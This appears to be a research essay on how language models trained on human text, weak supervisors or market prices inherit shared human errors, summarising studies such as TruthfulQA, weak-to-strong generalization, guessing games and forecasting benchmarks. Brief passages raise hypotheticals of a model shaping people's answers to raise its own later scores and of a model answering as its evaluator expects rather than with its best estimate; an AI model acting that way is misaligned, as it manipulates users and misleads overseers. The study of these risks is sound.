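An entrant in the coordination game has to predict what the others will write while they try to predict what she will write. A model trained on fixed text doesn't need to account for what the writers expect it to say, because they finished writing before training began and its predictions can't change the labels.

Training on text can be compared to a game with *r* = 1 in that neither scores the fact separately. They differ in that the game has many equilibria, while fixed text has a single best prediction for each context, namely the distribution of what people wrote. The writers may have been playing a coordination game, as analysts do when they keep their forecasts close to each other's. If so, the labels already contain their lean towards public information, and the model learns it as another shared error.

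When a model's outputs feed back into its labels, its error can persist after people correct their own. Suppose the livestock model's answers are 67 lb too low, and people then discover their mistake. Half of the new cards repeat the model's last answer, and the rest are people's own estimates, which are now right on average. Retraining reduces the model's error to 33 lb, and another round reduces it to 17 lb. If nine tenths of the cards repeat the model's answer, the error falls only to 60 lb and then 54 lb. If all of them do, the error never shrinks, and retraining would preserve any other answer too, as in the game with *r* = 1.

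A model that is only refit to each round's labels does not choose its answers for their effect on people. It would have an incentive to do so if training rewarded it across rounds, because answers that people copied would raise its later scores. Developers can also create a feedback loop without people by rewarding a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related danger, the self-fulfilling prediction, such as an AI's election forecast that influences the result. It proposes using a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the world, and having the system make predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. These measures would remove the incentive to influence the labels, but they would not remove a shared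 error that was in the text from the start.

### Is the truth the shortest explanation?

A model trained only to predict what people say may still have to represent what is true. Cookbooks, laboratory notes and school exercises contain many statements about boiling water, and one fact about its boiling point accounts for most of them. A model that learns this fact, and how particular sources depart from it, has less to store than one that learns every statement separately.

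Minimising log loss amounts to minimising the length of a code for the text. Minimum description length, a principle of learning, favours the explanation that makes the model and the coded data shortest in total. If each writer makes a different mistake, the mistakes take many bits to encode, while one rule generates all the right answers. But a false rule that everyone applies consistently may take as few bits to encode as the true one.

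Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. He then computed the right answer's share of the total probability that a model gave to the right answer and every wrong answer his generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The table gives the range of results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

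| How the training data got its wrong answers | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| A random error each time | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule applied to every problem of a type | 49.3–50.7% |
| An error picked by one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

The models favoured the truth slightly when the errors were unpredictable, and not at all when the errors followed a single false rule. The low share in the third row could mean that the models moved towards the false system, or just that they were less confident of the right answer but still gave it a higher probability than the particular wrong answer the rule selected.

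The false rule's frequency also mattered. Smaller models favored its answer over the right one in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the answers, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. This resembles the log-loss example, where most writers share one misconception.

It is unclear how far compression explains the results. Krestnikov argued in an earlier version of the work that models favour the truth more strongly as the false system takes longer to describe, but he has since withdrawn this claim. His evidence came from comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. When the wrong answers come in several forms, their probability is split among those forms, so the right answer wins such comparisons even if the model has no preference for it. Going from one false rule to two raised the right answer's win rate from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.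 Krestnikov also has no measured explanation for an exception to the pattern in the table, where a single false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem lost some probability to the truth.

The experiments used small models and artificial problems, so the percentages won't carry over to commercial systems. The results do support a limited form of the reply, that truth usually has an advantage over scattered mistakes but not over organised ones. Even where the reply holds fully, it concerns what a model represents internally, and the best predictor of *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) may well compute *f*(*x*) along the way and still output the sum.

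### Imitative falsehoods

The first well-known test of this argument was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers designed it to catch what they called imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely under the distribution of the model's training text. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 is a different kind of mistake, because the model had failed to learn multiplication. A model that predicts text better should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but more imitative falsehoods.

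The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged true answers, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access did so on 94%. In most model families, the largest versions did worst. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for instance, scored 17% lower than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Lin and colleagues gave three pieces of evidence that their choice of questions did not cause this trend, though they had discarded many that GPT-3 reliably got right. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although they had not been used to select the questions. Rewording the questions made little difference. And when the researchers changed one to three words in each question, turning it into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones. The style of the questions therefore did not explain the larger models' errors, though Lin and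 colleagues granted that some subtler weakness was harder to rule out.

The scoring counted "no comment" as truthful. With the helpful prompt, only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The prompt reduced GPT-3's falsehoods mainly by making it more cautious, since the share of answers that were both true and informative did not change significantly.

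Newer models do far better. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version that offers one right and one wrong answer to each question. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, which announced it, says the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is probably close to human level. It also reports that larger models now score higher than smaller ones, reversing the earlier trend, even without post-training. Post-training still matters a good deal, because models without it score well below chat models that match them on general ability tests.

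These scores need careful interpretation. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in the new version, such as their length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negations are partly a legitimate cue, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which the same classifier does little better than chance. The questions have been public for years, so models may also have been trained on them.

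Research on psychological myths also suggests that models do not simply repeat the average opinion. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people were more likely than LLMs to accept myths such as the idea that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. Online text contains both these myths and their refutations.

The improvement doesn't refute the argument about labels, which shows only that the best prediction includes whatever shared error is expected in a given context. A question about a famous myth often appears in text that debunks the myth, and a large model may be better at recognising this, which would explain why the trend reversed even without post-training. Post-training then adds labels from people who looked the answer up. Neither change would help with a mistake that appears in the textbooks and is shared by the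 raters, and TruthfulQA can't test for such mistakes because its writers needed to know the right answers.

### Students that learn from a weaker supervisor

To study what a model does with systematically wrong labels, researchers need labels whose errors they can check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger student model on these labels. For comparison, they also trained the same large model on correct labels. They reported the share of the performance gap between the small model and this comparison model that the student closed. A student that copied the small model perfectly would close none of it.

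Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperform the weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half of the gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict raters' choices, as a reward model does, the stronger models closed only about a tenth of the gap.

The students did copy some mistakes. A student that always answered correctly would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, as the derivation above implies. Their students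 had limited data, and the larger ones copied fewer errors, apparently because another model's mistakes are hard to fit. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the share of the performance gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) later found the same rise and fall in a theoretical analysis of simple image-recognition networks. With plentiful data, the student corrects its supervisor's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the gain. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proved that, in a theoretical model with biased weak labels, some error remains however much data is used, whether the strong model trains on those labels directly or rewrites them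 first.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) describe a much more favorable case, in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls to a tenth of its value, the student's falls to a hundredth. They also identify conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher. Li and Cai's account suggests how such different results can all be correct, since the outcome depends on which of the teacher's errors the student can represent.

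Filtering a weak teacher's labels can make them nearly as useful for training as correct ones. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was right, and kept only the labels it rated highest. On science and common-sense questions, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before this training. It reached 74.7% with unfiltered labels from a one-billion-parameter teacher, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct ones. But the method still requires some known answers, because the small network was trained on correct answers to other multiple-choice questions. The network also became less reliable when the type of task changed.

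Burns and colleagues point out that their experiments may make imitation look easier to avoid than it will be when the supervisors are people. Their student models had probably learned little about the errors small models make. A model trained on human writing has seen a huge number of human errors, so it may find them easy to predict, and could learn to answer as its human evaluator would instead of giving its own best estimate.

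## How well do language models predict what people believe?

Under squared loss, a model predicting people's answers scores better with its estimate of the average opinion than with the true answer only if the estimate is closer to that average. For example, the guesses on the cards at the livestock show averaged 67 lb too low, so a model that misjudged that average by more than 67 lb would have scored better by giving the real weight. Researchers have measured how well models predict people in games, gambles, surveys and group discussions.

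### Guessing a fraction of the average

In the usual laboratory version of Keynes's contest, each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should pick 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22, and one who expects them to pick 22 should pick 15. If everyone expects everyone else to continue this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0, the equilibrium. A player's depth of reasoning, or level, is the number of steps she takes.

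When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in 1995, their first choices averaged 36.73. Choosing 0 loses against such opponents, and the best choice is about 24.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models play 16 versions of the game that other researchers had run with people. The prompt gave the rules, described the opponents, and told the model it belonged to the same group as the opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence". Each model answered 50 times per version, with no feedback. The table covers the four 18-player versions for which people's average is known. The "best choice" is the number that would have hit the target exactly if the other 17 players had chosen as people did on average.

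| Opponents and target | People | Best choice | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
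| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models' averages were below people's in 18 of the 20 cases, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models are more sophisticated players than people. HSE University's press release about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, adds that models often play "too smart" and lose because they overestimate how logically people play. Llama 4 Maverick fits this description well. It chose too low a number in all four versions, and about 61% of its explanations across the whole study either cited the equilibrium or reasoned all the way down to it. A player who reasons this way works out what perfectly rational opponents would choose, and loses to anyone who better predicts what the actual opponents will choose.

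The other models fit the description less well. A good predictor should also choose below people's average, since the target is only a fraction of it. The models chose below the best number in 11 cases and above it in 9. GPT-4o was within about 2 points of the best number when the target was two thirds of the students' average, but 7 points too high when it was half, because it picked nearly the same number both times. Excess rationality can't explain the two-player games either. The lower number always wins with two players, so a player who chooses 0 can never lose and doesn't need to predict the other's choice, but none of the models' explanations included this.

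The models did take account of who they were playing. All five chose lower numbers against conference audiences than against first-year students. Wording also affected their choices. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average from 22 to 34 in Nagel's two-thirds game. The prompt told each model both to win and to regard itself as one of the group, so its choice could reflect an attempt to imitate a student as well as a prediction of what students would do.

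### Why studies disagree about depth

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (Lu, 2025) reports the opposite result. Its model agents reasoned at levels 0 to 1, less deeply than people did in earlier experiments, though they moved towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly.

The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models of different sizes in Nagel's two-thirds game. Those with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 53, 39, 43, 34 and 18, so the small ones chose numbers at least as high as people's 37. Older models were shallow too. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 to play a three-player version, and both picked 50. (The 72 students in that experiment averaged 29 against other students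 but 23 against the two models, so they expected deeper reasoning from the models than they got.)

The settings also differed. Lu's agents played one another over many rounds, while Alekseenko and colleagues' models played once against people described in a prompt. It is unclear how much models learn from repetition. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and argues that a model's size sets its depth of reasoning, which then stays fixed. In a repeated game where players pay into a shared pot, people's contributions fell from round to round, while the models' stayed flat or rose at every size. Lu used a different game, so both findings could hold.

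Most of the literature supports Alekseenko and colleagues. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people.

Newer models do not clearly predict their opponents better than older ones. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) entered models into recorded human sessions of the two-thirds game and gave them the averages from earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won 17% of their sessions, the highest rate among 20 models, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. A good win rate depends on group size, so the comparison between models is more informative than the percentages. Among the GPT models tested, GPT-4.1 won most often, although it is the oldest and the only one that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

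### Learning an opponent's strategy

In repeated games, a model can learn from its opponent's moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in two such games. In the first, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and took into account how its own moves affected them. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people (0.53 per round against 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1). GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model earned far less until the researchers had them predict the employer's move before each choice. GPT-4.1 then matched people, and the other two came closer.

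The higher earnings are weak evidence that the models predicted well. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. DeepSeek had been shirking in almost every round, which made it easy to catch, so merely varying its choices may have raised its earnings.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to three different depths. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and it was the only player whose score rose as its opponent became more sophisticated. It seems better than people at working out an opponent's strategy from its moves. This may not hold against human opponents, who may not follow one rule throughout a block of rounds as the programs did.

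### What people choose, and how they explain each other's choices

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used records of people choosing between two gambles in 9,831 problems. A simple rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the higher average payoff over many plays. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions of monkeys' choices were less rational and closer to what people did.

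With step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions also failed to show how much people disagree. For three of the four models tested with and without it, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices but also increased the squared error. The error probably rose because people often chose differently on the same problem, while the researchers used a single reasoned answer for each problem after finding that repeated answers were identical.

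In a second experiment, the models saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person wanted. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people made. Psychologists had already found that people also interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are. GPT-4o therefore predicted very accurately what people conclude from each other's behaviour, even though it was often wrong about the behaviour itself. A model trained to predict such conclusions can do so well and learn the mistake in them.

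### Simulated groups agree too much

Some researchers use groups of model agents as stand-ins for groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested this with 100 recorded group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant and gave it that participant's answer from before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle themselves. All ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either its chat mode or its reasoning mode.

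About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which may make the human groups look more divided than they were. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 45 human groups in which everyone posted and their simulated counterparts. All members ended with the same answer in 51% of these human groups, 85% of the chat-mode groups and 96% of the reasoning-mode groups.

Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, 99% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, 91% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed even when the agents couldn't see one another's messages. Only 31% of the chat-mode groups did, rising to 87% when the messages were visible. So the chat agents mostly agreed because they influenced one another, while the reasoning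 agents reached the same answer separately. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, so a larger simulated group would not be much more reliable.

### Confirming a false belief

To predict what someone believes, a model must also keep the belief separate from the fact. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest case of this in *Belief in the Machine*. A speaker says she believes something, for example that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. Fifteen models, including GPT-4o and several Claude 3 and Llama 3 models, answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% when it was false. They did better when the false belief was someone else's, answering correctly 80.7% of the time.

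The gap between the last two figures suggests that the models could often represent a false belief but did not always answer the question about it. Sometimes they corrected the speaker instead. In other cases GPT-4o replied that only the speaker could know what she believed, even though she had just told it. The question was itself odd, which may explain the reply. In this test the models' errors are the reverse of imitative falsehoods, because the fact interferes with the report of the belief. The results cover models from 2024 and earlier, not current ones.

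### Populations are easier than individuals

A model's choice in a game depends on its view of how one should play as well as its knowledge of people. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues had models make the first move in nine game scenarios many times, and compared the distribution of their moves with people's. They also had the models predict the distribution of people's choices directly. The table shows how far, on average, the answers would have to shift to match people's, on a scale from 0 to 100. A new sample drawn from the people's own answers would be off by 2.0.

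| Model | Making the move itself | Describing people's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |

These models can predict how people play much better than their own moves suggest. Most of the guessing-game studies judge a model's ability to predict people by the moves it makes, so they may underestimate that ability.

Individuals are much harder to predict. In a personality survey with five possible answers to each question, the best model guessed a person's exact answer 32% of the time from demographic details such as age and gender. The best result rose only to 49% when the model saw the person's other 49 answers. Models also understate how much people's answers vary. The leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in people's answers. Centaur-70B, trained on psychology experiments,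 reproduced 93% but was the worst model at describing a distribution directly.

Language models are good at predicting how a large population will split on a familiar kind of question, and how people interpret one another's behaviour. They are much worse at predicting one person's answer, choices that depart from a simple rational rule, and whether a group will reach agreement. A model trained on many people's labels can still benefit from predicting opinion, because it needs to predict only the average label in each context, not each person's answer.

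## Should a forecasting model learn from market prices or from outcomes?

A model can learn what a group believes directly from prediction market prices, instead of working it out from many people's answers. On Polymarket, Kalshi and similar sites, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and her purchase pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 70% push the price down by betting against the event. The resulting price serves as the group's probability for the event. It is both a report of what people pay and a public signal that everyone can see.

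A trader who holds a contract until it settles gains or loses money depending on the outcome, and anyone who finds a mistake in the price can make money by correcting it. These incentives usually keep prices close to the truth, but not equal to it. A trader who plans to sell early has to predict the later price rather than the outcome, like Keynes's speculator. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists thin trading, herding and traders' own mistakes as further sources of error. Some traders also manipulate prices.

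A developer can score a model's forecasts against today's market price, or wait and score them against the outcome. The outcome is a fact, but a single outcome gives very little evidence about whether a probability was right.

### Luck against shared error

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Its outcome gives the model a label of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. These labels average 0.7, but their variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The market price gives a steady label of 0.7 + *b*, where *b* is the market's error.

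Now suppose that the model trains on *N* events of this kind, which it can't tell apart, and that the market makes the same error on all of them. Under squared loss, the model learns the average label. Its expected squared error is then 0.21/*N* if it learns from outcomes and *b*² if it learns from prices, so outcomes are better once

*N* > 0.21 / *b*²

If the price is off by 0.05, outcomes are better to learn from than the price after 84 events. This takes 21 events if the price is off by 0.10, and 525 if it is off by 0.02. The table shows the expected squared error, in thousandths, when the price is off by 0.05. The last column assumes the developer knows roughly how large the price's error is, but not its direction, and weights the price and the outcomes accordingly.

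| Events (*N*) | Outcomes only | Prices only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 84 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.42 | 2.5 | 0.36 |

The calculation depends on the market making the same error across these events. If prices were unpredictably too high for some events and too low for others, their errors would average out, as the noise in outcomes does. Prices would then be the better target for any *N* because they vary less than outcomes.

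Learning from outcomes also depends on having enough similar events. A question about a weekly music chart comes up 84 times in less than two years, but a country that elects a president every four years takes 336 years to hold 84 elections. A model can also learn something from related events, though it is hard to say how many of them would teach it as much as one close match. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, name the combination of noisy outcomes and few similar events as one of the main difficulties in training forecasters.

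Outcomes also have practical drawbacks. They arrive late, and a yes or no doesn't show which of a model's searches or arguments helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* adds that rewarding a single outcome may teach a model to produce reasons for whatever happened instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand. Developers could avoid the wait by using questions already settled, but a model that can search the web may then find the answer. One precaution, described in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), is to keep only market questions that were still open when the model worked on them.

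### Training on prices

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to predict market prices, to avoid the noise in outcomes. The training questions came from the 512 most-traded yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, and each included a short news summary written by another AI system. Levy scored the models' forecasts by log loss against the market's current price.

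On the last 128 questions, which the models had not seen, the average loss fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the smallest model, from 0.98 to 0.31 for the middle one and from 1.00 to 0.41 for the largest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, had a loss of 0.62. All three sizes levelled off at about the same point, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

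These scores measure how far forecasts were from market prices, not from what later happened. They show that small models can learn to predict prices well, but a model that forecast outcomes more accurately than the market would have scored worse than one that matched the market's prices.

Levy also tested the effect of noise, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of the smallest model trained on the right answers. For another copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 100 or 0 at random, so that an answer of 70 became 100 with probability 0.7. A third copy got a reward only for writing its answer in the right format. The copy with right answers solved about 75% of the problems, the format-only copy about 67.5%, and the copy with random labels about 65% on average over several runs. With only 512 examples, the noisy labels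 were no better than no labels. But the right answers in this experiment correspond to market prices with no error, so it measures how much random outcomes hurt training and leaves out the effect of pricing errors.

Levy reports better results than a contemporaneous project that trained small models on outcomes, and thinks the noise in outcomes is the main reason. But no experiment compared training on market prices with training on outcomes using the same real questions. Levy also tried training on outcomes, and those models ended up answering 50% to every question. That attempt used different questions, from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and let the models look up old versions of Wikipedia articles.

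The training method also put outcomes at a disadvantage. It has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Levy's version divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and the model's forecasts are all close together. Training pushes the forecasts up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. Without that division, the size of each push under the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) depends on how far off the forecasts were, and the pushes balance when the forecasts are at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the pushes about equally strong. Since seven in ten of them are upwards, the forecasts drift towards 1.

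Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that this step makes models overconfident about chance events. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing it and says that it weakens the thesis's results on outcomes. The step doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%, but it makes the comparison between prices and outcomes unfair, because when the target is a price, every training update moves the forecast towards that price.

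Later work suggests that noise is manageable for larger models. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning on the outcomes of prediction-market questions to train a 35-billion-parameter model to do its own research. The model reached the accuracy of frontier models, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by 31%. Training also reduced its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

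### Why copying the price looks like skill

Developers also use market questions to test forecasting models, and a model that can see the price may score well with no other information about the event. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example in ForecastBench, a widely used forecasting benchmark. The paper's system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several AI agents research a question separately. Another agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined forecast away from 50% to correct for excessive caution. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets.

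| Forecaster | Given the price? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | No | 0.116 |
| Best overall model in the original ForecastBench results | Yes | 0.109 |
| Language model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| The market price itself | – | 0.096 |
| AIA Forecaster | No | 0.085 |
| AIA Forecaster | Yes | 0.075 |

The best earlier model would have scored better by repeating the price in its prompt. Another model in the original results, which did less well on the full benchmark, scored 0.096 on these questions, the same as the price. We can't tell from its score alone whether it worked out the probabilities or copied them. The difference matters when somebody asks about an event that has no market, because a model that copies would have no price to use.

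The AIA Forecaster beat the price, but 76 questions are too few to be sure by how much. Suppose every event has a 0.7 chance, and one forecaster always says 0.70 while another always says 0.75. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0025, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,300 independent questions. The gap between the AIA Forecaster and the price is larger, at 0.021, but when Alur and colleagues calculated the best mixture of the two, the 95% interval for the price's weight ran from 0 to 0.58.

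A model can also copy a market when nobody has given it the price. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that people often discuss a question and bet on it for years before it is settled, so their forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results. They add that ForecastBench scores unsettled questions against the human crowd's forecast. On those questions, a model gets the best possible score by finding and repeating the crowd's forecast.

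### Measuring what a model adds

Paleka and colleagues propose scoring a model by its edge over the crowd. The developer can then show the model the price, because a model that copies it has an edge of zero. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster had an edge of 0.021, while the best earlier model's edge was −0.013. The model's forecast and the crowd's must date from the same time. For models without search, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses the last price before each model's training data ends, because a market's closing price includes news up to the last moment.

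By this measure, the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* added little. They saw both news and prices for 1,367 events. The best model, GPT-5, had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market price, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents for each dollar staked. On a smaller set of events, models given only the price did almost as well on average as models given both the price and the news. The models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market was more accurate shortly before events resolved, when breaking news moved prices quickly.

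A model can also have an edge when its forecasts are worse than the market's. Alur and colleagues built a harder test of 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets. The AIA Forecaster scored worse than the price (0.126 against 0.111), but a mixture of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored better than either, at 0.106. The model's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the price did not.

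Another remedy is to hide the price. Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the main prediction-market sites and had it forecast markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models that were given only the question. On up to 1,502 events settled from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Three of the models have training cutoffs after that date, so their training data may include some outcomes. But the best score came from Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data is thought to end in March 2025, so memorized outcomes probably don't explain the whole result. The study doesn't compare the models with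 market prices.

Hiding prices completely is difficult. Levy checked the 1,024 news summaries from the price-training experiments and found that eight contained the market's current price or a figure close to it.

Researchers who test models on past events must also keep the outcome out of the search results. Filtering pages by date isn't enough, because websites update old pages and search engines rank them using later knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute still featured prominently. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results while markets were open, then repeated the searches after the markets settled. Even with date filters, the new results practically revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

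*ForecastGym* and Ye, Dineen and colleagues' *HINDCAST* (2026) both replay past markets using frozen sources. Ye and colleagues gave nine open-weight models access to Reddit posts written before a cutoff date and asked them about 216 settled markets. Searching the posts improved the Brier scores of eight models, at best from 0.234 to 0.179. It made forecasts worse on some subjects, especially whether a song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, but the models treated fans' excited posts as evidence that the song would.

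HINDCAST probably overstates how much searching helps, because Ye and colleagues selected markets for which an automated check that knew the outcome had found strong evidence in the archive. They also don't report the market's Brier score, so the results don't show whether any model was more accurate than the market.

*ForecastGym* does make that comparison. Tao and colleagues collected search results every two days for 150 questions that opened in September 2026, and hid any that showed the question's own market price. The best of four models scored 0.217, against 0.176 for the market, and mixing a model's forecasts with the price did slightly worse than the price alone. In the cases with the largest gaps, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Switching search services changed a model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference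 between the best and worst models.

The two mixtures gave opposite results, perhaps because the AIA Forecaster does more research of its own, or because the questions differed. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models do best relative to the market when the market is uncertain and worst when traders strongly agree. It also found that model and market errors were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.19 to 0.41), so a good mixture could beat both.

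Some tests of a forecasting model need neither prices nor outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other, for example whether its probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 1. Models that did better on some of these checks also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not make them more accurate.

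### When a price target helps and when it holds a model back

Learning from prices brings a model closer to the truth as long as the model's error is larger than the market's. If the price is off by 0.05, learning to match it improves a model that is off by 0.15 but worsens one that is off by 0.03. Levy's small models started far from market prices, so learning from prices could improve them a lot.

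The models in *ForecastGym* probably did too. A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of an unavoidable part due to luck and the forecaster's squared error. The gap of 0.041 between the best model and the market therefore suggests that the model's forecasts were typically at least 0.2 away from the best available estimate. A better training target would reduce only part of that error, since it can't supply news the model failed to find.

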